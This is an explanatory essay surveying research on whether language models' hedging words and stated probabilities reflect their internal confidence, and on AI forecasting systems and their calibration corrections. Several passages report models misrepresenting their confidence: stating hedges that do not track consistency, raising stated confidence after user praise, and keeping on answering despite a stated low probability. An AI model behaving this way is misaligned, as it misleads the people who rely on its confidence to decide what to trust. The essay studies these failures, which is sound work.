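Yona and colleagues tested five models that were among the best at the time: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and three sizes of Google's Gemini. They used two sets of factual questions, one of real user queries and the other (PopQA) full of obscure films, books and people. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models expressed any uncertainty, and their scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. Even the best of them averaged only about 80% intrinsic confidence on PopQA.

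Telling the models to convey their uncertainty helped a little. On PopQA, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.53 to 0.58 and Gemini Ultra's from 0.54 to 0.70. Adding worked examples raised GPT-4 Turbo's score to 0.63 but lowered Gemini Ultra's to 0.53. The models used more cautious phrases, but they often hedged answers they gave consistently and stated less consistent ones without hedging.

Asking for uncertainty can also change the answer itself, so comparing prompts measures more than tone. When asked who wrote the screenplay for the film *The Dress*, the model answered Harold Pinter without hedging under the ordinary prompt, but "probably Alex van Warmerdam" under the prompt with worked examples.

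Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, repeated the exercise with 16 models and ten sets of questions covering facts, mathematics, science and common sense. They also compared the judge's decisiveness ratings with human ratings of the same phrases, and found a correlation of only 0.21 for the 2024 method, against 0.67 for their own version. Small differences between the 2024 scores may therefore mean little. The finding that default answers contained no expressions of uncertainty is safer, because noticing a missing phrase takes no fine judgment.

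With no instruction about uncertainty, the 16 models' averages ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Liu and colleagues then tried four simple instructions, such as asking the model to express uncertainty as a human would. They picked the best instruction for each model and set of questions after seeing the results, which inflates the scores, but the averages still reached only 0.50 to 0.62. The wording of the instruction made little difference. Twelve more elaborate strategies, including personas, promised rewards and step-by-step instructions, added at most about 0.08 to the average of a model given a simple request.

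MetaFaith proposes a method of the same name, based on metacognition, the human ability to monitor one's own thinking. A strong model (GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the tests) writes an instruction for the target model. The most effective kind describes the target as good at sensing its own uncertainty and includes examples of uncertain language. The method doesn't require retraining the target or access to its internals. Averaged over the question sets, these instructions raised scores by up to 0.30 compared with no instruction and by up to 0.24 compared with a simple request, and accuracy hardly changed.

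To find out whether the talk of self-monitoring mattered, the researchers removed it and kept the example phrases. These are the scores on PopQA, with instructions written by GPT-4o:

| Model | Simple request | Example phrases only | Phrases and self-monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

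In every model except Gemini, the example phrases account for most of the gain. The self-monitoring text also helps, but the models may simply have lacked words for expressing doubt, or a sign that they were allowed to use them.

A model could match the best score in the table, 0.75, by expressing 50% confidence in every answer. Human raters preferred MetaFaith's replies to those from the simple request 83% of the time, so the replies were probably better than that. But people may also like a generally more modest tone, and their preference doesn't show that the replies were modest in the right places.

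Liu and colleagues also found that making a model's confidence match the facts is a separate problem. Two of three existing methods for doing this lowered faithfulness scores from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. The third, temperature scaling, had mixed effects. More recently, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reported that leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7.

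### Whether "likely" has a stable meaning

These scores are based on the assumption that a model's "likely" should mean what people mean by it. But a reader who knew a model's habits could still interpret the word if the model used it differently but consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency, a weaker requirement, in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using 11 sets of questions.

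For each phrase, one study averaged a model's intrinsic confidence across all the sentences in which the model used that phrase on one set of questions. If the average for "likely" is 80%, "likely" means 80% for that model on that kind of question. The study then checked how far this average was from the model's confidence when it used the phrase on new questions.

The average error was between 0.08 and 0.16 on new questions of the same kind, and between 0.12 and 0.29 on different kinds of questions. GPT-5's error went from 0.11 to 0.26, so a reader who had worked out what its phrases meant on one subject could be off by about 26 percentage points on another. Part of the shift follows the difficulty of the questions, since for several models the confidence behind a phrase was higher on question sets where the model was more accurate.

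The phrases also differed little in meaning. The models' confidence in individual answers ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 100%, but the averages for different phrases fell in a narrow range. The standard deviation of these averages was about 16% of their mean for GPT-5 and about 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro's small error across subjects (0.12) is therefore less impressive than it looks, because the error can't be very large when all of a model's phrases mean nearly the same thing.

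Most models kept their phrases in a similar order across subjects, but largely because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of any uncertain phrase as an entry in the ranking. Without that entry, the rank correlation between subjects fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B, although it did not fall for Qwen3 1.7B. For many models, then, a reader learns much more from whether the model qualifies an answer at all than from whether it writes "probably" or "possibly".

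When Liu and Cohan gave four models an instruction like MetaFaith's, the confidence levels behind the models' uncertain phrases moved closer together. The standard deviation fell from 22% to 15% of the mean for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 29% to 13% for Llama 3.1 8B. The choice of phrase therefore carried less information about a model's confidence, even though this kind of instruction is known to raise faithfulness scores. This is consistent with part of the gain coming from a softer tone overall, but a model could also gain by hedging the answers it is unsure of with phrases that all mean much the same. The study's prompts asked for short replies with at most one uncertain phrase per sentence, so the results might differ for longer answers.

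### Reasoning models

Many current assistants write out long reasoning before they answer, and users may take this as a sign of care. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on difficult questions in mathematics, science, law and other subjects, and judged the wording of each step of the reasoning.

Repeating the question is a poor way to measure confidence in a step, because each run may take a different route. The researchers therefore restarted the model ten times from the point just before the step and counted how many continuations agreed with the original. They also estimated confidence from the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, and from those probabilities combined with the network's hidden states.

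Gani and colleagues also average only over the range of confidence a model uses, so their scores aren't comparable with the older ones. Under the older method, when a model's confidence stays within a narrow range, many of the ten bands are empty, and the score depends on how the researcher handles them. This may explain some odd results in earlier work, such as the 0.00 that both Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini got on one of MetaFaith's question sets. Those scores are odd because wording unrelated to confidence would score at least 0.5 if every band contained answers.

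Two of the models, QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored between 0.65 and 0.79 on the new measure. They stayed fairly decisive even when they were usually wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the DeepSeek model answered 6% of the questions correctly, while its steps had an average decisiveness of 0.68.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two ordinary assistants with versions trained on long worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the results on graduate-level science questions, with confidence estimated from hidden states and token probabilities together.

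| Model | Decisiveness | Intrinsic confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning-trained | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning-trained | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |

Reasoning training made the models sound much less sure, filling their working with hesitation, self-questioning and corrections, but their estimated confidence did not fall. The models may have picked up the style of the worked solutions without the doubt a reader would infer from it.

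The estimate may also be partly at fault. Token probabilities measure how predictable the next words are, so a model that has learned to write "wait, maybe I should check" can assign those words a high probability even though they express doubt. An estimate that compares the content of restarted steps seems less likely to have this problem, but the table doesn't use it.

For whole pieces of working, the correlation between decisiveness and confidence was 0.63 when the researchers estimated confidence from token probabilities and 0.10 when they used repeated sampling. Gani and colleagues suggest that models may not have a single uncertainty signal that wording could express.

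MetaFaith-style instructions improved accuracy here but left the average faithfulness score about the same on all three estimates. The faithfulness gains reported in 2025 came from models that answer without long reasoning, so they are a poor guide to how an instruction will affect a reasoning assistant.

### Numbers instead of words

A user can avoid the ambiguity of "likely" by asking for a number, but the number may have its own problems. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. On eight tasks with fixed answer options, they compared each rating with the probability the model gave its chosen option.

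The average correlation across individual questions was 0.135, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation between averages over whole tasks was higher, at 0.48, but mostly because assistants tend to score higher than base models on both measures. Among the assistants alone, it was about zero. The assistants' ratings were also worse calibrated than those of base models, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.29 against 0.19.

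Many of the models gave nearly every answer a similar high rating, so the ratings did little to separate good answers from bad ones. Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel that discards much of the information available inside the model. The researchers acknowledge that the answer probabilities are a flawed standard too, so a weak correlation can come from bad ratings, bad probabilities, or both.

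The researchers put a few words of criticism, approval or irrelevant text in front of the question. All three raised the model's stated confidence and weakened its relationship to the answer probabilities. Asking the model to report its internal probabilities did not significantly improve the match. If a user praises an assistant and its confidence rating goes from 7 to 9, the increase reflects the praise and probably doesn't mean the answer is more likely to be correct.

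The ratings can still help choose between answers, even if an 8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of being right. In a small test with GPT-4.1 nano, Zhang and colleagues drew 16 answers to each question and took a vote. A simple majority was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by a three-level statement of confidence raised this to 75.3%, and weighting by the 0-to-10 rating instead raised it to 78.3%.

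### Confidence that does not guide the answer

A stated probability ought to affect what a model does when mistakes are expensive. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this by letting models decline to answer. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer cost a penalty λ that the prompt announced, and declining scored zero. A model that gives itself a probability *c* of being right can expect

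*c* − (1 − *c*) × λ

points from answering. This is above zero only when *c* is greater than λ / (1 + λ). With a penalty of 1, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 10 the threshold is 91%, and with a penalty of 100 it is 99%.

The models' stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose to 100, which is reasonable, since a penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. But their decisions hardly changed either, and they almost never declined to answer. Telling them to also use their confidence when deciding made no real difference.

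The researchers then made the decision for the models by applying the formula to their stated confidence. The table shows results for four of the ten models on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 and above, with points scaled to the size of the penalty.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Points when the model decides | Points when the formula decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
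| GPT-5 mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning mode | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |

The formula improved every model's score, but all ten still scored below zero, which is what a model would get by declining every question. The gain shows that the models should have declined far more often. It is weaker evidence that their stated confidence was any good, and that confidence was badly calibrated on these questions, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.47 and 0.85.

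Wang and colleagues write that current models "know" they might be wrong and fail to act on it. That describes GPT-5 nano, which reported 51% confidence on average but kept answering when only near-certainty could justify it. It describes the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next less well. That model reported 94% confidence on average, so its estimates often justified answering at a penalty of 10, but those estimates were too high.

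GPT-5 nano's behaviour is the more worrying for someone seeking advice, because it shows that a model can state a probability without using it to guide its answer. If the bakery owner asked, an assistant might tell her that her second shop has a 20% chance of making a profit, and still write her an enthusiastic plan for opening it.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found the opposite in a different test. They gave four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model, 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They recorded the models' confidence, then asked the same questions again with a fifth option for declining. Low confidence in the first round predicted declining in the second, with an effect about ten times as large as those of the other explanations they tested. When they pushed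 the internal activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B, toward higher confidence, it declined less often, and pushing them toward lower confidence had the reverse effect.

The two results can both be right. Kumaran and colleagues' prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and advised the model to be safe, or, in another phase, gave it an explicit confidence threshold. Wang and colleagues gave a penalty and left each model to work out the threshold. Models may be able to follow a threshold without being able to derive one, or a general request for caution may affect them more than a numerical threshold does. The choice of models also matters. Kumaran and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B but excluded it because it declined only 4% of the time, so their result applies to models that are willing to decline.

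### What agreement between answers can show

Much of this evidence treats agreement between repeated answers as the model's confidence, but 20 identical answers may only repeat one mistake that the model learned from its training text. Yona and colleagues discuss a model trained on conspiracy forums that repeats a falsehood every time. They think it should state the falsehood flatly, because cautious wording would misrepresent its confidence. This view counts a repeated mistake as a belief. It is consistent and matches the MASK benchmark's separation of honesty from accuracy, but it means that a false claim in confident wording can get a perfect faithfulness score, so readers can't use the score to decide whether to trust an answer.

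Agreement that overstates the model's confidence is more damaging. A post-trained assistant that estimates an 80% chance of being right may still give the same answer all 20 times. The method then counts its intrinsic confidence as 100% and treats a flat statement as appropriate, when it should include a "probably".

The way researchers collect the answers matters too. Liu and colleagues used beam search, which gathers a model's highest-probability replies instead of drawing replies at random. If each reply counts equally, an answer with a 95% probability has the same weight as one with a 1% probability, so the share of replies that agree doesn't show how often a user would see that answer. Liu and colleagues also say they left other confidence estimates out of their main experiments because those matched the models' wording poorly in early tests. In Gani and colleagues' study, repeated sampling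 matched the wording worst.

The objection has much less force when the answers disagree. Whatever the model believes about the bridge, it contradicts itself in nine answers out of 20, and someone who asks once and reads "It opened in 1931" can't tell. Ambiguous questions could also produce disagreement, but Yona and colleagues excluded them from their test as far as they could. Flat wording therefore loses information when answers vary between runs. If the answers never vary, a high faithfulness score may be higher than it should be.

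## Cautious forecasts and how they are corrected

A forecast is usually a number, so vague wording can't obscure it, but the number may still poorly reflect what the model has worked out. Assistants are mostly overconfident on exam and trivia questions. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) report the reverse for questions about the future in *AIA Forecaster*. Their model's probabilities were too close to 50%, and a simple formula that moved them toward 0% or 100% made them more accurate.

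### The AIA Forecaster

Alur and colleagues work at AIA Labs, part of the investment firm Bridgewater. Their system takes a yes-or-no question and runs a language model, by default OpenAI's o3, many times:

1. Ten agents research the question separately. Each one chooses its own searches, reads the results, decides what to look up next and ends with a probability.
2. A supervisor agent reads the ten explanations and looks for disagreements, such as two different figures for how often similar events have happened. It runs more searches to settle them and makes a new forecast. The system uses that forecast if the supervisor has high confidence in it, and otherwise keeps the average of the ten.
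3. A formula pushes the result away from 50%.

They tested the system on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public collection covering subjects like politics, markets and sport. Members of the public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, had already answered the same questions.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Public survey (median answer) | 0.1451 |
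| o3 on its own | 0.1221 |
| Superforecasters (median answer) | 0.1110 |
| AIA Forecaster | 0.1076 |

The system's lead over the superforecasters is too small to be statistically significant. It did worse on 1,610 harder questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet works as a forecast. On those questions it scored 0.126, compared with 0.111 for the market price (lower is better). A weighted mix of the two scored 0.106, so the system's forecasts contained some information that the price lacked.

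Nearly all these events had already happened when the system forecast them, so a search could return the answer by accident. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results gave away the answer. When they removed every suspicious result, or scored the suspicious questions as if the system had said 50%, the average score changed by less than 1%.

The difference between o3 on its own and the full system is an elicitation gap, and the published figures allow a rough breakdown:

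| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One agent | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten agents | 0.1140 |
| Average of ten agents, pushed away from 50% | 0.1076 |

The last figure equals the score of the complete system, so the final result doesn't show what the supervisor contributed. In a separate comparison, the supervisor improved on a single forecast (0.1125 against 0.1199), but averaging alone would give more than half of a gain that size. When Alur and colleagues asked a model to merge the ten forecasts without new searches, it did worse than the plain average because it gave too much weight to outliers.

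Averaging helps for a mathematical reason. On any question,

average squared error of the forecasts = squared error of their average + variance of the forecasts

Suppose three agents say 50%, 70% and 90%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. The average forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09, and the remaining 0.027 is the variance of the three forecasts. Because variance is never negative, the average forecast scores at least as well as a randomly chosen agent does on average, whatever the outcome. Agents built on the same model disagree because one misses an article, another relies on the wrong historical comparison, and the model's output is partly random. On the market questions, most of the gain from averaging came from the first five agents.

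### Pushing a forecast away from 50%

The last step is Platt scaling, which turns a probability *p* into a corrected probability *p′*:

*p′* = sigmoid(*a* × logit(*p*) + *b*)

Here logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and sigmoid turns the result back into a probability. When *b* is zero, the formula raises the odds to the power *a*, as in the invented table of five forecasts, where the power was five. Values of *a* above 1 push probabilities toward 0 or 100%, and values below 1 pull them toward 50%. The number *b* moves every forecast in the same direction, which helps if a forecaster says "yes" too often or too rarely.

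With *a* = 1.7 and *b* = 0, a forecast of 60% has a logit of 0.405. Multiplying by 1.7 gives 0.689, and the sigmoid of 0.689 is 0.67. The table shows this forecast, a forecast of 85%, and the average forecast of 20% that the bakery owner's model gave for her second shop.

| Forecast | Corrected forecast | Squared error if it happens | Squared error if it doesn't | The correction helps on average if such events happen |
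|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 0.160 → 0.112 | 0.360 → 0.443 | more than 63% of the time |
| 85% | 95% | 0.023 → 0.002 | 0.723 → 0.903 | more than 90% of the time |
| 20% | 9% | 0.640 → 0.834 | 0.040 → 0.007 | less than 14% of the time |

Correcting a forecast hurts the score more when the forecast is wrong than it helps when the forecast is right. At 85%, the correction improves the score by 0.02 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.18 if it doesn't, so it helps on average only if events the forecaster puts at 85% happen more than 90% of the time. Lowering the bakery forecast from 20% to 9% would be an improvement only if events the model puts at 20% happened less than 14% of the time, and nobody has checked that for advice about small shops.

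Alur and colleagues set *a* to the square root of 3, about 1.73, and left *b* at zero. They took the value of *a* from a theoretical paper by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden (2022) to avoid fitting it to their own test questions. When they instead fitted the formula on a different set of forecasting questions, the score was 0.1104, and the gain shrank by more than 40%. The best correction evidently varies between sets of questions, so the system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a version of Platt scaling that can differ by question source.

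Platt scaling with *b* at zero can't move a forecast from one side of 50% to the other. When it corrects for caution, it lowers a 40% forecast, which makes the forecast worse if the event happens. The research behind the forecast therefore has to be good enough to put it on the right side of 50%.

### Hedging by the model or by the average

Alur and colleagues write that a model will often forecast 60% when the true probability is about 85%, and 95% when the outcome is certain. They say this hedging likely comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, but they did not test this. A test would require forecasts of the same events from a base model and its post-trained version, and OpenAI has not released the base model behind o3. They also report that changing the prompt did little to reduce the hedging.

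The two examples in their appendix are much milder than that description. In the first, o3 forecast whether an index of US corporate bonds would be higher a month later. It noted that the index rises in about 61% of months, started at 62%, listed some risks and settled on 60%. The index rose. Lowering the forecast from 62% to 60% worsened the Brier score by 0.016, while the formula would have improved it by about 0.05 by moving 60% to 67%. The model also mistakenly described 60% as slightly above the historical rate of 61%. Nothing in its reasoning suggests that it first reached a figure like 85% and then lowered it.

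The second example is about the swimmer César Cielo's world record in the 50 metres freestyle. Based on the 14 years the record had stood, the model calculated that it had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week. The model then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for the approaching Paris Olympics and a possible error on Wikipedia. This worsened its score by 0.0005. Swimmers tend to break records at big meets, so some allowance for the Olympics was reasonable.

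Averaging can produce forecasts that are too cautious even if no agent hedges. Suppose three agents start from even odds, and each finds a different piece of evidence that makes the odds 3 to 1. Each correctly says 75%, so the average is 75%. But somebody with all three pieces of evidence would multiply the odds to 27 to 1, which is 96%. The average is too low because it doesn't combine the agents' evidence. If all three had read the same article, 75% would be right, and moving it further from 50% would be a mistake. Raising the averaged odds to a power can correct the forecast, and the ideal power is 3 in the first case and 1 in the second. For agents that share a model but search separately, it is probably somewhere in between.

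The value of 1.73 fits this explanation, since Neyman and Roughgarden's paper is about combining the judgments of experts. Better evidence comes from Alur and colleagues, who applied the same formula to the superforecasters' median forecasts and found that a power of 1.72 worked best. Forecasts made by people, without reinforcement learning, therefore needed almost the same correction as the system uses.

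The best power for the AIA Forecaster was 2.27, so the model may add some extra caution. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the human panels averaged eight people per question and each system forecast started from ten agents. A cleaner test would fit the correction to individual agents' single forecasts, where averaging can't cause the caution.

### An agent that abandoned its own calculation

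FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, examined a single agent with no averaging in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026). The study used 1,417 questions from October 2025 that had resolved by the end of that year. The agents searched a frozen collection of web pages saved when the questions were new, so they couldn't look up the outcomes. The prompt asked for the most accurate forecast possible and gave no advice about forecasting, to approximate what a paying user of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would get. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the four models tested, with a Brier score of 0.131.

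The researchers then asked expert human forecasters to look for serious errors in Opus's reasoning on 130 questions. They chose roughly the worst 5% of its forecasts by score, and roughly the worst 5% compared with a stronger forecaster that FutureSearch had built. They also ran the agent again and kept only errors that it repeated. The experts considered most of the 130 forecasts good despite their bad scores, but found significant errors in 24. In one type of error, Opus produced a very good forecast and then retreated to a more conservative starting estimate.

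Schwarz (2026), in *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, describes four cases from the audit:

| Question | What the agent worked out | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would New York's mayoral election draw more than 1.3 million ballots? | The primary drew 1.1 million, and general elections usually draw 1.22 times as many, which gives 1.34 million | 25% | Yes, over 2 million |
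| Would the UN Security Council adopt a ceasefire resolution by the end of the year? | The US could sponsor a resolution endorsing its own peace plan, as it had before | 8% | Yes, in that way |
| Would the US or Venezuela confirm direct contact by the end of the year? | Escalation itself creates pressure to talk | 10% | Yes |
| Would the Argentine peso fall by at least 8% by the end of the year? | Seven paragraphs on why it would fall, and one bullet point on the election result that prevented it | 85% | No, about 5% |

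The New York case is the clearest. The agent estimated a turnout of 1.34 million, which was above the threshold, but it called the ratio of 1.22 "unstable across cycles" and gave a probability of only 25%. Some caution was justified, because the estimate was only 3% above the threshold and a ratio below 1.18 would have put it under. The calculation supports a forecast of perhaps 50% or 60%, which would have been much better than 25% without being confident. The estimate was also far too low, since turnout passed 2 million.

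The peso forecast errs in the other direction, giving a high probability based on a one-sided argument. Schwarz calls the cautious cases rare in the title of his post. He guesses that pressure during post-training to avoid overconfidence makes models avoid stating conclusions they have justified. He also considers that the behaviour may be intentional, because it stops a model from acting on surprising evidence.

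These cases also show a different kind of caution from the one Alur and colleagues describe in the Bridgewater paper, where forecasts drift toward 50%. In New York the agent instead drifted toward the view that nothing unusual would happen, and ended up on the wrong side of 50%. Platt scaling with *a* = 1.7 would turn the agent's 25% forecast into 13% and raise the squared error from 0.56 to 0.75. A positive *b* would help, but it would also raise every other forecast, including the 85% for the peso. That would be worthwhile only if events in general happened more often than the agent predicted.

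The evidence from the whole set of questions suggests that they did not. Liptay and colleagues describe the agents' calibration curves as sagging, like those of human forecasters on prediction platforms. A curve that sags below the line of perfect calibration means events happened less often than forecast.

They also split each Brier score into parts:

Brier score = difficulty of the questions + calibration error − refinement

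Refinement measures how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't, so it is closely related to discrimination. Calibration error here averages squared gaps, unlike ECE. Opus scores about 0.131 (0.199 + 0.005 − 0.073), where 0.005 is calibration error and 0.073 is refinement. Even a perfect correction curve could therefore remove only about 0.005, or 4% of the score. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the smallest calibration error (0.003) but the worst overall score (0.165), because its refinement was so low.

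The way FutureSearch chose the cases also makes caution look more common than it is. If a perfectly calibrated agent gives each of a hundred events a 10% chance, about ten of them will happen, and those ten forecasts will score among its worst. A careful agent lists arguments on both sides, so an auditor who knows the outcome will usually find the right argument in the text next to a low number. Comparing Opus with a stronger forecaster reduces this problem by showing that a better forecast was possible at the time, but it doesn't remove it, because the researchers still used the outcomes to find the largest differences.

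### Errors in the reasoning

The experts found that the most important failures concerned what political and business leaders want and whether they will do what they say. In October 2025, during a two-week warning strike, the president of a Nigerian university staff union said that the next stage "will be total and there will be no going back". Opus gave a 72% chance of a new strike lasting at least a week. The president had also said that the union would meet again to decide, which the agent noted during its research but left out of its final analysis. FutureSearch's stronger forecaster gave a 30% chance, based on progress in the negotiations and the union's habit of allowing a grace period. No new strike took place. Platt scaling would have raised Opus's forecast from 72% to 83%.

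In another case, Opus gave a 30% chance that Brazil's lower house would pass a long-delayed bill on recycling and waste. The house approved it 12 days before the UN climate summit opened in Brazil. Opus did not look into why the government might want the bill passed then, and none of its 17 searches mentioned the climate. In a second run, Opus found the connection to the summit but still gave only 35%, because it relied on the bill's history of delays. Only the second run looks like a failure to use available evidence, since the first run's research missed the connection.

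Opus answered 200 questions, chosen for their difficulty, eight times each. On 75 questions, its forecasts fell on both sides of 50%, so averaging them could help. On 89, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side. Some of these may have been good forecasts where the unlikely outcome happened, but neither averaging them nor stretching them away from 50% would have improved the scores.

FutureSearch's stronger forecaster had a Brier score of 0.119, against 0.130 for Opus on the same questions (lower is better). The forecaster averages several runs, looks at forecasts for related questions, corrects for past calibration errors and checks its reasoning for known biases. Better refinement contributed about twice as much to its advantage as better calibration. Liptay and colleagues equate a difference of 0.010 in Brier score with an advantage of 50 percentage points on one question in 25, or 10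 points on every question.

The stronger forecaster's explanations also gave more prominence to ways the forecast could be wrong. A model ranked ten features of each explanation by prominence, and discussion of how the forecast might fail ranked in the top three in 38% of the stronger forecaster's explanations, compared with 10% of Opus's. Part of the difference comes from a fixed structure that FutureSearch imposed on the stronger forecaster's explanations. Still, the forecaster that expressed more doubt in its reasoning also made better forecasts, so simply telling a model to be bolder is unlikely to reproduce the gain.

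A detailed prompt with forecasting tips improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.141 to 0.129 when the model worked from research prepared in advance. A similar prompt made no difference for the Opus agent, which did its own research.

### What works in live tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments on events that haven't happened yet, which rules out leaked answers. Companies and hobbyists enter bots, and Metaculus adds simple ones of its own. These search the news, run one standard prompt five times and submit a combined forecast. The scores are logarithmic. If two forecasters give probabilities *p* and *q* to the outcome that occurs, the first one's score against the second is 100 × ln(*p* / *q*).

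In the autumn 2025 tournament, the five best bots with elaborate scaffolds beat a plain bot by 5 to 11 points per question. Plain bots were improving by about 0.9 points a month as new models came out, so a good scaffold gave about the same gain as nine months of model progress, with a range of roughly six to twelve months. After surveying 39 bot makers, Metaculus concluded that scaffolds make a much larger difference once everybody uses the best models.

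Platt scaling, a statistical correction, gave a smaller but significant gain. It lowered the Brier score of bot forecasts from the first half of 2025 by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. This doesn't show that the bots were too cautious, since Platt scaling can also correct overconfidence with a power below 1.

In autumn 2025, 38% of the prize-winning bots capped their forecasts, for example by never going above a fixed maximum, and among the winners capping was associated with higher scores. One reason is the scoring rule. Suppose one bot forecasts 99.9% and another forecasts 95%. If the event happens, the first scores 5 points more than the second, and if it doesn't, the first scores 391 points less. The higher forecast scores better on average only if such events fail to happen less than about 1.3% of the time, and misreading one article is enough to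 produce a confident mistake. A bot can cap its forecasts and also stretch them, as Bridgewater's correction does, because it can move 60% to 67% and still never forecast 99.9%.

The spring 2026 survey, in which Metaculus compared the methods of about 41 bots with their scores, weakened the case for both recommendations. Capping had almost no correlation with performance (−0.03). Bots that pushed their forecasts outward by formula tended to score lower (−0.30), although this result is not significant after correcting for the 33 features tested. Makers of weaker bots may be more likely to try a formula, or newer models may need less correction. Either way, a power fitted to o3 in 2025 may not suit a model from 2026.

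Caution in these tournaments can also come from the standard prompt, which includes an instruction to lean toward the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is often sound advice, and 67% of the yes-or-no questions in spring 2026 resolved "no". But a bot that follows it too closely will seem too cautious for reasons unrelated to post-training. The FutureSearch agent had no such instruction, so its caution in the New York case needs another explanation.

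Metaculus also ran eight models in both a standard version and a version with more reasoning effort, and all eight scored higher with more effort. GPT-5.1 averaged 4.6 points in its standard version and 11.3 with high effort. A user who doesn't change the setting may therefore get a noticeably worse forecast than the same model could give.

### How far the bots have come

Metaculus also asks a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records, to answer some of the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 20 points per question, meaning the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability. In spring 2026 the difference was 1.25 points, or about 1% less probability, and no longer statistically significant. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The best plain bot came 18th of 173,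 whereas a plain bot had come second of 96 a year earlier, so scaffolds had become more important.

Metaculus found that combining between two and ten of the best bots gave similar results, and that adding weaker bots after that made the forecasts worse. This is consistent with the averaging formula, which compares the average forecast with the typical member of the group, because adding weak bots makes the typical member worse.

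A ForecastBench leaderboard from 20 April 2026, reproduced in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, still had superforecasters ahead of the best AI system by 70.9 to 67.9 on an index where higher is better. In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, found that AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. On 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, on the blog Telling the Future, compares results like these to exhibition matches because the cup is not a strict head-to-head test. Its author, who works with the forecasting company Preseen, says AI agents are still overconfident in their own reasoning, among other flaws.

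Ordinary models may be catching up with the specialized systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts models like ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind, down from the earlier estimate of nine. On a newer set of 2,386 questions, FutureSearch reports a score of 0.116 for its own forecaster and 0.120 for an agent running Claude Opus 5, with overlapping margins of error. An agent running the older Claude Opus 4.8 did worse, at 0.132. A few months of model progress therefore improved the score more than FutureSearch's scaffold did for the newest model, although the company was testing its own product.

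Using one of these systems is much like using any other assistant, only slower and more expensive. For the post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Astral Codex Ten's author asked FutureSearch's system whether Americans would get half as many colds by 2040. The system had read 16 websites after two minutes, and after five minutes it gave a probability of 7%, which nobody will be able to score for years.

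People making decisions often face conditional questions, such as "if we do this, how likely is that?" The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, and the systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. A correction fitted on ordinary questions may therefore not suit conditional ones. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten expected gradual improvement but thought the systems still trailed the best human forecasters.

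### Overconfident about facts and cautious about the future

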